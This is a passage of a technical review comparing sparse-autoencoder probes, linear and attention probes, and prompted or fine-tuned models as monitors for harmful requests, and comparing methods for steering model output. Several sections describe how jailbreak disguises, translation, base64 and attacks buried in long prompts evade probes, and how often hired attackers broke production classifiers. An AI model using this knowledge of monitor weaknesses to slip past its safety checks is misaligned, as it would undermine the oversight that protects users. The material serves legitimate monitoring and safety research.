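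They also disguised the prompts. The training set included four jailbreaks, such as a role-play scenario and a string of characters optimised to break the model's refusals. Two other jailbreaks appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. They created difficult negatives by embedding harmful text in a harmless request. In training, the request might be to count the words in the text. In the out-of-distribution set, it was to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words. A probe that had learned to recognise particular disguises or dangerous vocabulary should therefore fail.

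The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set of new jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on five or more latents came much closer, and those on about 20 were nearly perfect on in-distribution data, but their performance dropped more on the new jailbreaks than the dense probe's did.

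Smith and colleagues at first suspected that the SAEs were the problem, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models had not been trained on the model's own conversations and might have lacked the concepts that matter in them. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the harmful-intent prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

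The probes on reconstructed activations help explain why fine-tuning was not enough. On the out-of-distribution set, they lost 0.048 AUROC with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly by gathering the relevant information into fewer latents, while much of the information the SAE had dropped stayed missing.

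The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have done measurably better. A harder task might have given a sparse probe room to win. The result still counts against the original argument for sparse probes, which was that a dense probe would pick up misleading patterns and fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Combining information from several tokens

The main evidence on the other side came from Anthropic, where Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary experiments on detecting prompts related to bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". They took each latent's maximum activation over all tokens in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of reading only the last token. A latent for dangerous pathogens therefore counts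 even if the prompt mentions the pathogen early and ends with a polite request.

With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets. The largest gap, an AUROC of 0.96 for the latents against 0.90 for raw activations, was on a set that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64. On the "human" set, raw activations from the last token did better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that pooling, which gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, may have led it to overfit the synthetic training data.

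The SAE also had an advantage in this comparison because its training data contained extra synthetic biology text (up to 90% of the mix for the SAE behind the 0.96 result), which gave it better latents for this one subject. This may also partly explain why these latents still worked on translated text while Gemma Scope's "living room" latent did not. When latents did worse than raw activations, adding a classifier's prediction from the residual (the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct) closed the gap. This agrees with Google DeepMind's reconstruction result, since in both cases the missing part held information about the label.

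Bricken and colleagues max-pooled their baseline too, taking the maximum of each entry of the activation vector over all tokens. Using the same pooling for both methods puts the baseline at a disadvantage. A latent is meant to represent one concept, so its maximum measures how strongly that concept appeared anywhere in the text. But a single entry of a raw activation vector usually has no meaning of its own, so a vector of maxima from different tokens mixes unrelated information.

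A better way to combine raw activations is an attention probe, which learns two vectors. One, *q*, determines how much each token counts, and the other, *v*, reads the property from it:

score = Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub> (*v·h*<sub>t</sub>), where *a*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*q·h*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*q·h*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the activation at token *t*, and the weights *a*<sub>t</sub> add up to 1. If one phrase in a long prompt reveals the answer, the probe can learn to give that phrase most of the weight. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might improve both methods.

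Kantamneni and colleagues tested max-pooling SAE latents across tokens on a random sample of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of tasks, and max-pooling raised this to 19.6%. When the researchers used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines, and included an attention probe among the baselines, the figure fell to 8.7%. On the task of deciding whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, the last-token baseline scored 0.780, the best pooled SAE probe 0.805 and the attention probe 0.872.

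The three win rates correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks in the paper's results table. The drop from 9 to 4 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, but counts this small give a poor estimate of how often SAE probes win in general. The comparison also left out an attention probe on SAE latents, so the baseline had a better form of pooling than the SAE probes. Nobody has published an attention probe's score on the bioweapons data, so the latents might have kept their advantage on translated text even against that baseline. Smith and colleagues expected an attention probe to do well on harmful intent, although pooling of any kind added little there. They found that reading the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well as max-pooling, presumably because the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that point.

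### Were the comparisons fair?

Using layer 20 for every task probably hurt SAE probes more than the baselines. A model may represent a concept as one or two clean directions at layer 12 but as a blend of many weaker ones at layer 20. A dense probe can still combine the weaker signals, but a probe with 16 latents cannot. Choosing the layer separately for each method would remove this bias, but each added layer means more candidate probes and a greater chance that one scores well on validation by luck, especially when validation data are scarce. The effect may be small, but the published results don't rule out that SAE probes would do better with a layer chosen for each task.

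A second complaint is that the baselines came from five families of classifier, while the SAE probes were all logistic regressions. The imbalance is smaller than it sounds, since six SAE probes with ten penalty strengths each would give 60 candidates, against 50 for the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that having so many SAE candidates may even have hurt the SAE results, because more of them could score best on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse when the team skipped the quiver test and compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. Logistic regression was usually the strongest baseline, so removing the other four families would have changed little.

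The rule for choosing latents is a more serious concern. Ranking latents by the difference in their average activity between classes favours those with large values over those with smaller values that separate the classes better. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for scale improves probes with fewer than 32 latents. Their 16-latent probes were therefore weaker than they could have been, but their 128-latent probes, which did better overall, should be largely unaffected. For the covariate-shift test, the team chose an SAE because descriptions of its latents had been published, although it was sparser, with 114 active latents per token, than the SAEs they preferred elsewhere.

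The complaint about the harmful-intent study is that Smith and colleagues used SAEs to help clean the data before they trained the probes. They acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", because a dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have done worse on new data. An SAE probe could have been misled too, for example by the question-mark latent. One could settle this by training both probes on the uncleaned data, then training each again on a copy cleaned using its own method, with the same amount of analyst time for each. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the faults in the data without SAEs, given more time.

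None of these complaints alone explains the results. The fixed layer and the latent-selection rule mainly affect probes with few latents, and data cleaning affects only one study. However, several of the unmatched choices favoured the baselines, and the average differences in the 113-task study were small. The evidence therefore supports the claim that SAE probes add little to a good set of baselines more strongly than the claim that SAE probes are inherently worse.

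### Newer SAEs and remaining exceptions

To check whether the negative results apply only to the SAEs of 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Later work has used the 113 tasks as a benchmark, and the average score hardly changes from run to run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports five runs on one SAE with different random seeds, in which probes with five latents had a mean accuracy of 0.806 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Averaging over many tasks removes most of the error that makes any single task unreliable, so a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs is unlikely to come from the random seed. The difference could still depend on which tasks the benchmark includes.

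In October 2026, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow tested a new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* that learns a linear transformation of the activations together with the dictionary. On another benchmark, with 36 tasks, it clearly beat older SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. On the 113 tasks the improvement was marginal, and in one comparison with larger dictionaries an SAE design from 2024 did better. The researchers nonetheless write that "improved SAEs (including our own) have addressed these objections", referring to SAEs' failure to beat probes on raw activations. Their experiments do not support such a broad claim, because they limited the probe on raw activations to a small number of the vector's 2,304 entries to match the SAE probes, whereas a practitioner would use the whole vector. The restricted comparison tests whether latents are more informative than single entries, which few people doubt.

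Kantamneni and colleagues also raised the possibility that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only slightly, and they suggested studying simple models whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) goes further and uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can compare each method with the correct answer. It scores methods by F1, which combines the share of a feature's appearances that a method catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each of these features is a real component of the data, so the gap cannot come from vague or badly chosen labels, as it might with harmful intent. However, the regressions had a very large number of correct labels, so the result doesn't show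 how the methods compare when labels are scarce, which is where SAEs had seemed most promising.

Some studies still favour SAE probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared ways to monitor a model's outputs. SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on most of the monitoring tasks when the compute budget did not allow an extra prompt describing what to look for. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported gains, using pooled latents converted to binary values, but their baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted their own pooled latents to binary values, the results got worse.

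Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that these findings need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, which latents they keep, which classifier they train and what they compare it with. They propose varying those choices while holding the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning budget fixed. The tuning budget, at least, is easy to match. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a set of challenges about models' written reasoning, gives linear, attention and SAE probes 50 tuning trials each. The researchers use validation data to pick the best trial, with a score that rewards correctly identifying both positives and negatives. They also set the decision threshold on the validation data and keep it for the out-of-distribution test, as anyone deploying the probe would have to do.

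## Monitors in use: activation probes against prompted and fine-tuned models

For a company screening live traffic, the main alternatives to the linear probe that SAE probes failed to beat are a language model prompted to judge the text and a smaller model fine-tuned on the same labels. The probe is attractive mostly because it costs so little, so the comparison has to include cost as well as accuracy.

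### Building a monitor and paying for it

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, build a prompted monitor by giving a language model the message and two possible verdicts, then comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. This produces a score, so they can choose the alarm threshold. To build a fine-tuned monitor, they replace the layer that predicts the next token with a linear classifier and train the whole network on labelled messages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also try an intermediate approach, retraining only the last layer of the guarded model and reusing the computation below it.

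A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A small monitor with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for a message of 1,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only two operations per activation entry. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work this out for a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 entries each:

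2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

That is about 1/21,000 of what the small monitor needs, and a probe on a single layer would need about a millionth. These figures hold only if the guarded model is running anyway and the company can read its activations. A company that rents its model through an API that returns only text would have to run a second model to get activations, which would use up most of the saving.

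### What the studies compared

McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" messages, where a model's mistake could cause serious harm. Anthropic's earlier study covers prompts about biological weapons, and its later one covers whole exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) monitor agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

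| Study | Training labels | Test data | False-positive rate | Compute for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic messages, written and labelled by GPT-4o | Six outside datasets, five of them natural text | 1%, alongside AUROC | About a millionth of a language-model monitor |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | About 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful | New disguises and human attackers' prompts | Averaged over 0.1% to 10% | About 0.1% of the guarded model (illustrative) |
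| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | 3,175 prompts, with attacks labelled mainly by experts | Very long prompts, long conversations, jailbreaks | 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts | Under 1/10,000 of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Scores from a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 | About 7,000 exchanges with human attackers | 0.1% on public chat logs | Close to zero |
| Alfano and colleagues | Over a million passages, labelled by a language model | Held-out agent transcripts | 5% of harmless validation transcripts | 0.6% less output, plus one extra GPU |

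Probes do about as well as medium-sized models when judged by AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes averaged above 0.91 on the outside datasets, about the same as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while prompted models with 27 and 70 billion did better. In Anthropic's earlier study, the best probes performed between two fine-tuned models that used 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the guarded model. Retraining one layer did about as well as a fine-tuned model that used 25%. The Anthropic team notes that longer training might have improved its small models, so these baselines may be weaker than they could be.

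The design of the probe matters as much as the choice of baseline. When a probe averages over all tokens, a harmful sentence in a long prompt barely changes the score. In the Gemini study, an averaging probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, and a standard attention probe missed 88%. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. A probe that scored short windows of text and kept the highest score missed 3% without training on long prompts. The plain linear probe may also have been poorly tuned. On datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, a linear probe trained with the Gemini study's code had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression those researchers had used.

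Monitors are often compared without being given the same labelled data. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but the probe had been trained on over a million labelled passages. Fine-tuning a text model on the same passages would show how much of the gap comes from the labels. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with as few as 32 labelled messages from the target datasets, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that they did not give the fine-tuned models the same messages. GPT-4o also labelled their training and test data, so trained monitors could learn how it applied the label "high stakes", an advantage the prompted monitors lacked. This is less worrying because human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o.

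### Why one number is not enough

If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones too high for practical use. Even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million messages. At that rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes messages and the best language model caught 55%.

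Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found larger gaps between ranking and detection. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Agents make this harder because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the errors are independent, a harmless task with *n* checks triggers an alarm with probability

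1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check has about a 40% chance of raising at least one in ten independent checks. Two monitors tested at "5%" are therefore comparable only if both count false alarms in the same unit, such as per message or per task.

Weighted averages can hide just as much. The Gemini researchers combined nine error rates into one score, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with an error of 2.04%, and the probe they selected scored 2.64%. Under an earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, two probes came first with 0.87% and 0.88%, and Flash fell to eighth with 1.32%. Flash made the same mistakes under both weightings because it gave only a yes or no and had no threshold to adjust,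 while the researchers could reset the probes' thresholds to suit the new weights. Under the earlier weights, an attention probe that missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper's text says one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but its main results table contradicts this. The error bars are wide, so the best probes and the best prompted models probably performed similarly.

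### Plotting accuracy against cost

A better summary plots each monitor as a point, with cost per message on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful messages caught at a fixed false-positive rate on the vertical axis. Removing every monitor that costs more and catches less than another leaves a frontier. A company can reach any point on the straight line between two monitors by sending a random share of its messages to each. The engineer with the chatbot can then choose the highest point she can afford. A probe that catches slightly less than Flash at a ten-thousandth of the cost belongs on this frontier, although it would rank below Flash on accuracy alone.

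If the curve's vertical axis shows a weighted score, changing the weights can still reorder the monitors, so each important kind of test data needs its own curve. The costs can also be uncertain. In its earlier study, Anthropic withheld the true figures for commercial reasons and used illustrative ones for the probe and the retrained layer. The probe is certainly cheaper than a separate model, but readers cannot tell exactly at what point a retrained layer becomes worth its cost.

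### A two-stage monitor

A monitor can also combine a probe, which takes little compute, with a prompted model, which takes more. Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A prompted model catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A probe with a low threshold catches 95% and flags 5%. In a two-stage monitor, the probe scores every message and the prompted model reads only those the probe flags.

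The average cost per message is *C*<sub>1</sub> + *f·C*<sub>2</sub>, where *C*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the probe, *C*<sub>2</sub> the cost of the prompted model, and *f* the share of messages the probe passes on. If the prompted model costs 1 and the probe 0.0001, and the two make unrelated errors, the results are:

| Monitor | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Cost per message |
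|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Probe alone | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.0001 |
| Probe, then prompted model | about 86 | about 500 | about 0.05 |

The two-stage monitor catches slightly less than the prompted model alone but raises far fewer false alarms, so the two are not yet being compared at the same false-positive rate. The company could lower the prompted model's threshold in the two-stage monitor until it flagged 20% of the harmless messages it read, which would bring false alarms back to 10,000. If it then caught 98% of the harmful messages it read, the two stages together would catch 93, which is more than the prompted model catches alone, and would cost a twentieth as much. They can't catch more than 95, because the prompted model doesn't read the messages the probe lets through.

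The two stages reduce false alarms only if they make different mistakes. As *Agentic Security* (2026) points out, a second stage that repeats the errors of the first adds nothing. In the worst case here, the probe also flags all 10,000 harmless messages that the prompted model would wrongly flag. The company would still save 95% of the cost, but would get no fewer false alarms than with the prompted model alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a fine-tuned text classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other, which makes a probe a good complement to a text model.

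The rule for choosing which messages the probe passes to the expensive model also has to suit real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues send the messages whose probe scores are closest to the median, which works on test sets that are half high-stakes. In traffic that is almost entirely harmless, the median message is an ordinary one, so this rule would waste the expensive model's compute on ordinary messages. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) applies its rule to each message separately instead of filling a quota from a batch. In the Gemini study, the probe classifies the clear positives and clear negatives, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending under 10% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, though the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data and the error bars overlap.

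Anthropic's later system uses a probe to pass about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, then averages the two scores. It needs about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier and an eighth of the compute of an earlier two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first published system. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first system. However, the two-stage system without a probe had refused only 0.036%, so although the probe clearly reduced compute, these figures are not evidence that it reduced refusals.

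### A sparse autoencoder probe in production

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes what the company calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal information from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire could not train on these messages for privacy reasons, so it trained its probes on synthetic text and tested them on real traffic. It reports that SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, unlike in most of the classification experiments.

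Goodfire included a strong text baseline, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, which is a much smaller language model. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire therefore argues for the probe on grounds of flexibility, since a company can add a probe for a new category without retraining a whole model.

Its other headline comparisons are less well matched. The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama 3.1 8B model scored 51% when prompted, but only the probe had been trained on labelled examples. Goodfire also says the probe costs 10 to 500 times less than prompted models with similar performance. Llama runs alongside the agent's own model solely to supply activations, so the probe isn't reusing any that were already available. Most of the saving therefore comes from using a small model, and fine-tuned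 DeBERTa is even smaller than Llama.

### What deployment cannot show

People can check the alarms that a monitor raises on live traffic, but they have no list of the harmful messages it misses. In the two-stage example, if a monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages, the other ten are among nearly a million unflagged messages, and a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of those to expect to find one. A refusal rate of 0.05% therefore puts an upper limit on false alarms but doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

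Companies fill this gap with synthetic examples and hired attackers. Synthetic examples can be too uniform. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of the spam examples a language model wrote for them were very similar to each other. Hired attackers give more realistic evidence, but their attacks rarely succeed. Attackers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's new system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in the earlier two-stage system in 569,000. If the new system had been as weak as the old one, they would still have found at most one serious weakness nearly half the time.

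Deployment shows that a company found a monitor's cost and false alarms acceptable, but not that the monitor beat every reasonable alternative. A company that tried a probe and dropped it also has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely heavily on internal test data, so outsiders cannot test a stronger monitor on the same messages.

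## Steering experiments: sparse autoencoders against prompting and fine-tuning

A steering method has to bring a concept into the text a model is writing without otherwise spoiling that text, which is more than a monitor has to do to recognise the concept. SAEs had looked promising for steering since 2024, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a single latent and Claude began to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. But a prompt can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge, and one striking latent is little evidence about the many thousands of others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared SAE steering with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts.

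### How AxBench works

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes short labels for the latents of Gemma Scope's SAEs. AxBench takes 500 labels for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". For each one, the test runs as follows:

1. A language model writes 144 training examples. Half are responses that contain the concept, and half are responses that don't.
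2. Each method prepares its intervention. Difference-in-means and the fine-tuning methods use the training examples. The SAE method takes the latent that the label came from. For prompting, a language model turns the label into an instruction, which goes in front of the user's request.
3. The steered model answers ten requests, drawn at random from a public collection, at several steering strengths.
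4. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the request (*i*) and fluency (*f*).
5. The answers to five of the requests determine the best strength for that concept, and the answers to the other five give the score.

The total for one answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any rating is 0

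Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) show the effect. When they amplified a latent for China and asked the model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it described the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0, although an ordinary average would have been 1. When they amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer received 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

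The harmonic mean suits steering because it gives a score of zero to both of the usual failures. If the intervention is too weak, the concept never appears, and if it is too strong, the model repeats one word or stops answering the question. Because these failures score zero, a low average can hide some good answers. An average of 0.165 could mean that 11 answers in 100 score 1.5 and the other 89 score zero.

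### The fine-tuning methods and the results

Anyone willing to collect the 144 examples could also use them for few-shot fine-tuning, which makes it a natural baseline. LoRA fine-tuning keeps each of the model's weight matrices *M* fixed and adds a small learned correction *AB*<sup>⊤</sup> to it, where *A* and *B* have only a few columns each. Training adjusts *A* and *B* to make responses that contain the concept more likely.

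LoReFT trains on the same responses but edits activations instead of weights:

*h* → *h* + (*hP + b − hR*)*R*<sup>⊤</sup>

The columns of *R* are a few perpendicular directions, and *hR* gives the activation's components along them. The formula replaces those components with the learned values *hP + b* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. LoReFT makes this edit only at the prompt tokens.

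AxBench also introduces ReFT-r1, a method that learns one direction per concept. Its training objective combines those of a linear probe and a steering method, so the same direction has to detect the concept and produce it. ReFT-r1 therefore gives researchers a labelled dictionary of directions, much as an SAE does, but someone must first name each concept and supply examples.

| Method | What it uses for each concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
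|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The label | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training examples | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Training examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training examples | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Training examples | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The latent behind the label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting ranked first without using any of the training examples, but it beat LoReFT only on the larger model, and the two were level on the smaller one. The SAE did badly on both models at every layer tested.

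### What labels changed

In AxBench's second test, each method scores texts for the presence of a concept. Difference-in-means reached an average AUROC of 0.942, a prompted language model 0.929 and the SAE 0.695. Much of the SAE's deficit reflects a difference in labels. Difference-in-means used 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE relied only on a published description that might be wrong. Using the same examples to choose the latent that best separated them raised the SAE's score to 0.917.

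The detection data were also easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, presumably because a language model writing about apple trees uses words such as "orchard". On Garg's scale, which here runs from this classifier's score to 1, difference-in-means covers about a third of the range, and the SAE with the better-chosen latents covers less than 4%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method would find a concept that word counts can't identify.

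Choosing better latents barely changed steering scores. On Gemma 2 9B, the new latents scored 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the originals. Giving the SAE the same labels as the other methods therefore removed most of its deficit in detection but none of it in steering, so the two deficits must have different causes. Similarly, difference-in-means was the best detector in the benchmark but scored about a quarter as high as prompting at steering.

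The source of the concepts also affects fairness. Every concept began as an SAE label, which may favour the SAE because it nominally has a latent for each one, but a wrong label lowers only the SAE's score. For example, if a latent labelled "apple trees" actually responds to lists of plants, steering with it produces lists of plants and scores zero. Prompting and fine-tuning use the label itself, so they produce text about apple trees and the judge scores it well.

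### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains the steering result by distinguishing latents that mainly respond to what is in the input from latents that mainly make the model more likely to output particular words. Published labels describe the texts on which a latent is active, so they are more informative about what the latent responds to than about how it affects the output.

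To find latents of the second kind, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. They then run the model once on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability *p* and the vocabulary size *N*, the latent's output score is approximately

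(1 − *r/N*) · *p*

The calculation takes one pass through the model and needs no labelled examples. A corresponding input score measures how many of the tokens that most activate the latent are among the same 20.

In Gemma 2, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and latents in late layers high output scores, and few scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A latent at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 promoted "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Dropping latents with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the promoted words, whereas dropping the same number at random made no significant difference.

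Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts, keeping only SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but they are comparing against AxBench's published figures. In their own runs, the SAE scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, so the filter raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

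They suggest the higher starting point could come from a different sample of requests or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also averaged each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first. For example, suppose one fluent answer is full of the concept but ignores the request, and another answers the request without the concept. Both score zero under AxBench's method. If the ratings are averaged first, concept and relevance each come to 1 and fluency to 2, so the score is 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises it most when a method's answers fail in different ways.

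Arad and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from AxBench, so those methods did not benefit from the more lenient scoring. Those scores also cover every concept, while the filtered SAE score averages only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. The paper does not report how many passed, but even a threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of randomly chosen latents. The filtered SAE cannot steer towards the missing concepts, while a prompt would still work. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts with the same judge and report the share of concepts that remain.

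Even taken at face value, the layer 20 result is a little weaker than the paper's text suggests. The paper reports that the SAE reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, but that figure compares the SAE's 0.546 with LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, which puts the SAE at 87%. Prompting scored 1.075.

Later evidence supports the central observation better than it supports the ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the most effective at producing it. It suggests that an SAE may split one concept over several latents, so neighbours of the top latent can steer about as well.

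### Different labels, easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring method but replaced its labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the tags their writers had chosen, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matched pairs of latent and tag.

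With these pairs, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. It stayed behind prompting on the same pairs, even though the paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Several things differ from AxBench at once:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Automatic description of a latent | Tag that matches the latent's activity | Fewer wrong labels, which helps only the SAE |
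| Concepts | 500 per layer, often narrow | Popular topics | Easier for every method |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | Unclear |
| Strength | Chosen per concept on 5 requests | Chosen per pair on 15 requests at a time | Less noise in the choice |
| Latents tested | One for every concept | The 50 best-matched pairs | Removes many failures |

The researchers emphasise the strength setting. They write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but AxBench describes choosing a strength separately for each concept. The number of requests used to make that choice did change, from five to 15. If every latent gave a usable answer 11% of the time at its best strength, all five answers at that strength would score zero in 56% of cases, and the choice would often be random. With 15 requests, the figure falls to 17%. Prompting has no strength to choose, so this noise hurts only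 its competitors.

A control in the same study suggests that the noise was not the main problem. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their own procedure but the original Neuronpedia labels, and the SAE scored about as badly as in AxBench. Their steering strengths, judge and number of requests therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. Their use of clamping (fixing the latent at a chosen value on every token) cannot explain most of it either, because AxBench had found clamping less effective than adding the latent's direction.

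The remaining possible explanations for the gain are the labels, the concepts and the selection of latents. In another control, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the selected latents' original Neuronpedia labels, and these latents still steered better than random latents with Neuronpedia labels. So part of the gain comes from selecting latents that steer well, regardless of their labels. The output score contributed only modestly. It is less clear why matching latents to real posts worked when AxBench's selection of latents by labelled examples had failed. A plausible reason is that AxBench needed a latent for each of its 500 concepts, however poor the best match was, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the clearest matches and drop the rest.

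Easier concepts explain another part of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and LoRA would probably have improved too. But the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used the original concepts, so "on par with LoRA" compares an SAE on easy topics with LoRA on hard ones. Only prompting was tested on the same pairs as the SAE. Their concept ratings were nearly equal, so most of the remaining gap between them must come from the relevance and fluency ratings, which steering tends to lower.

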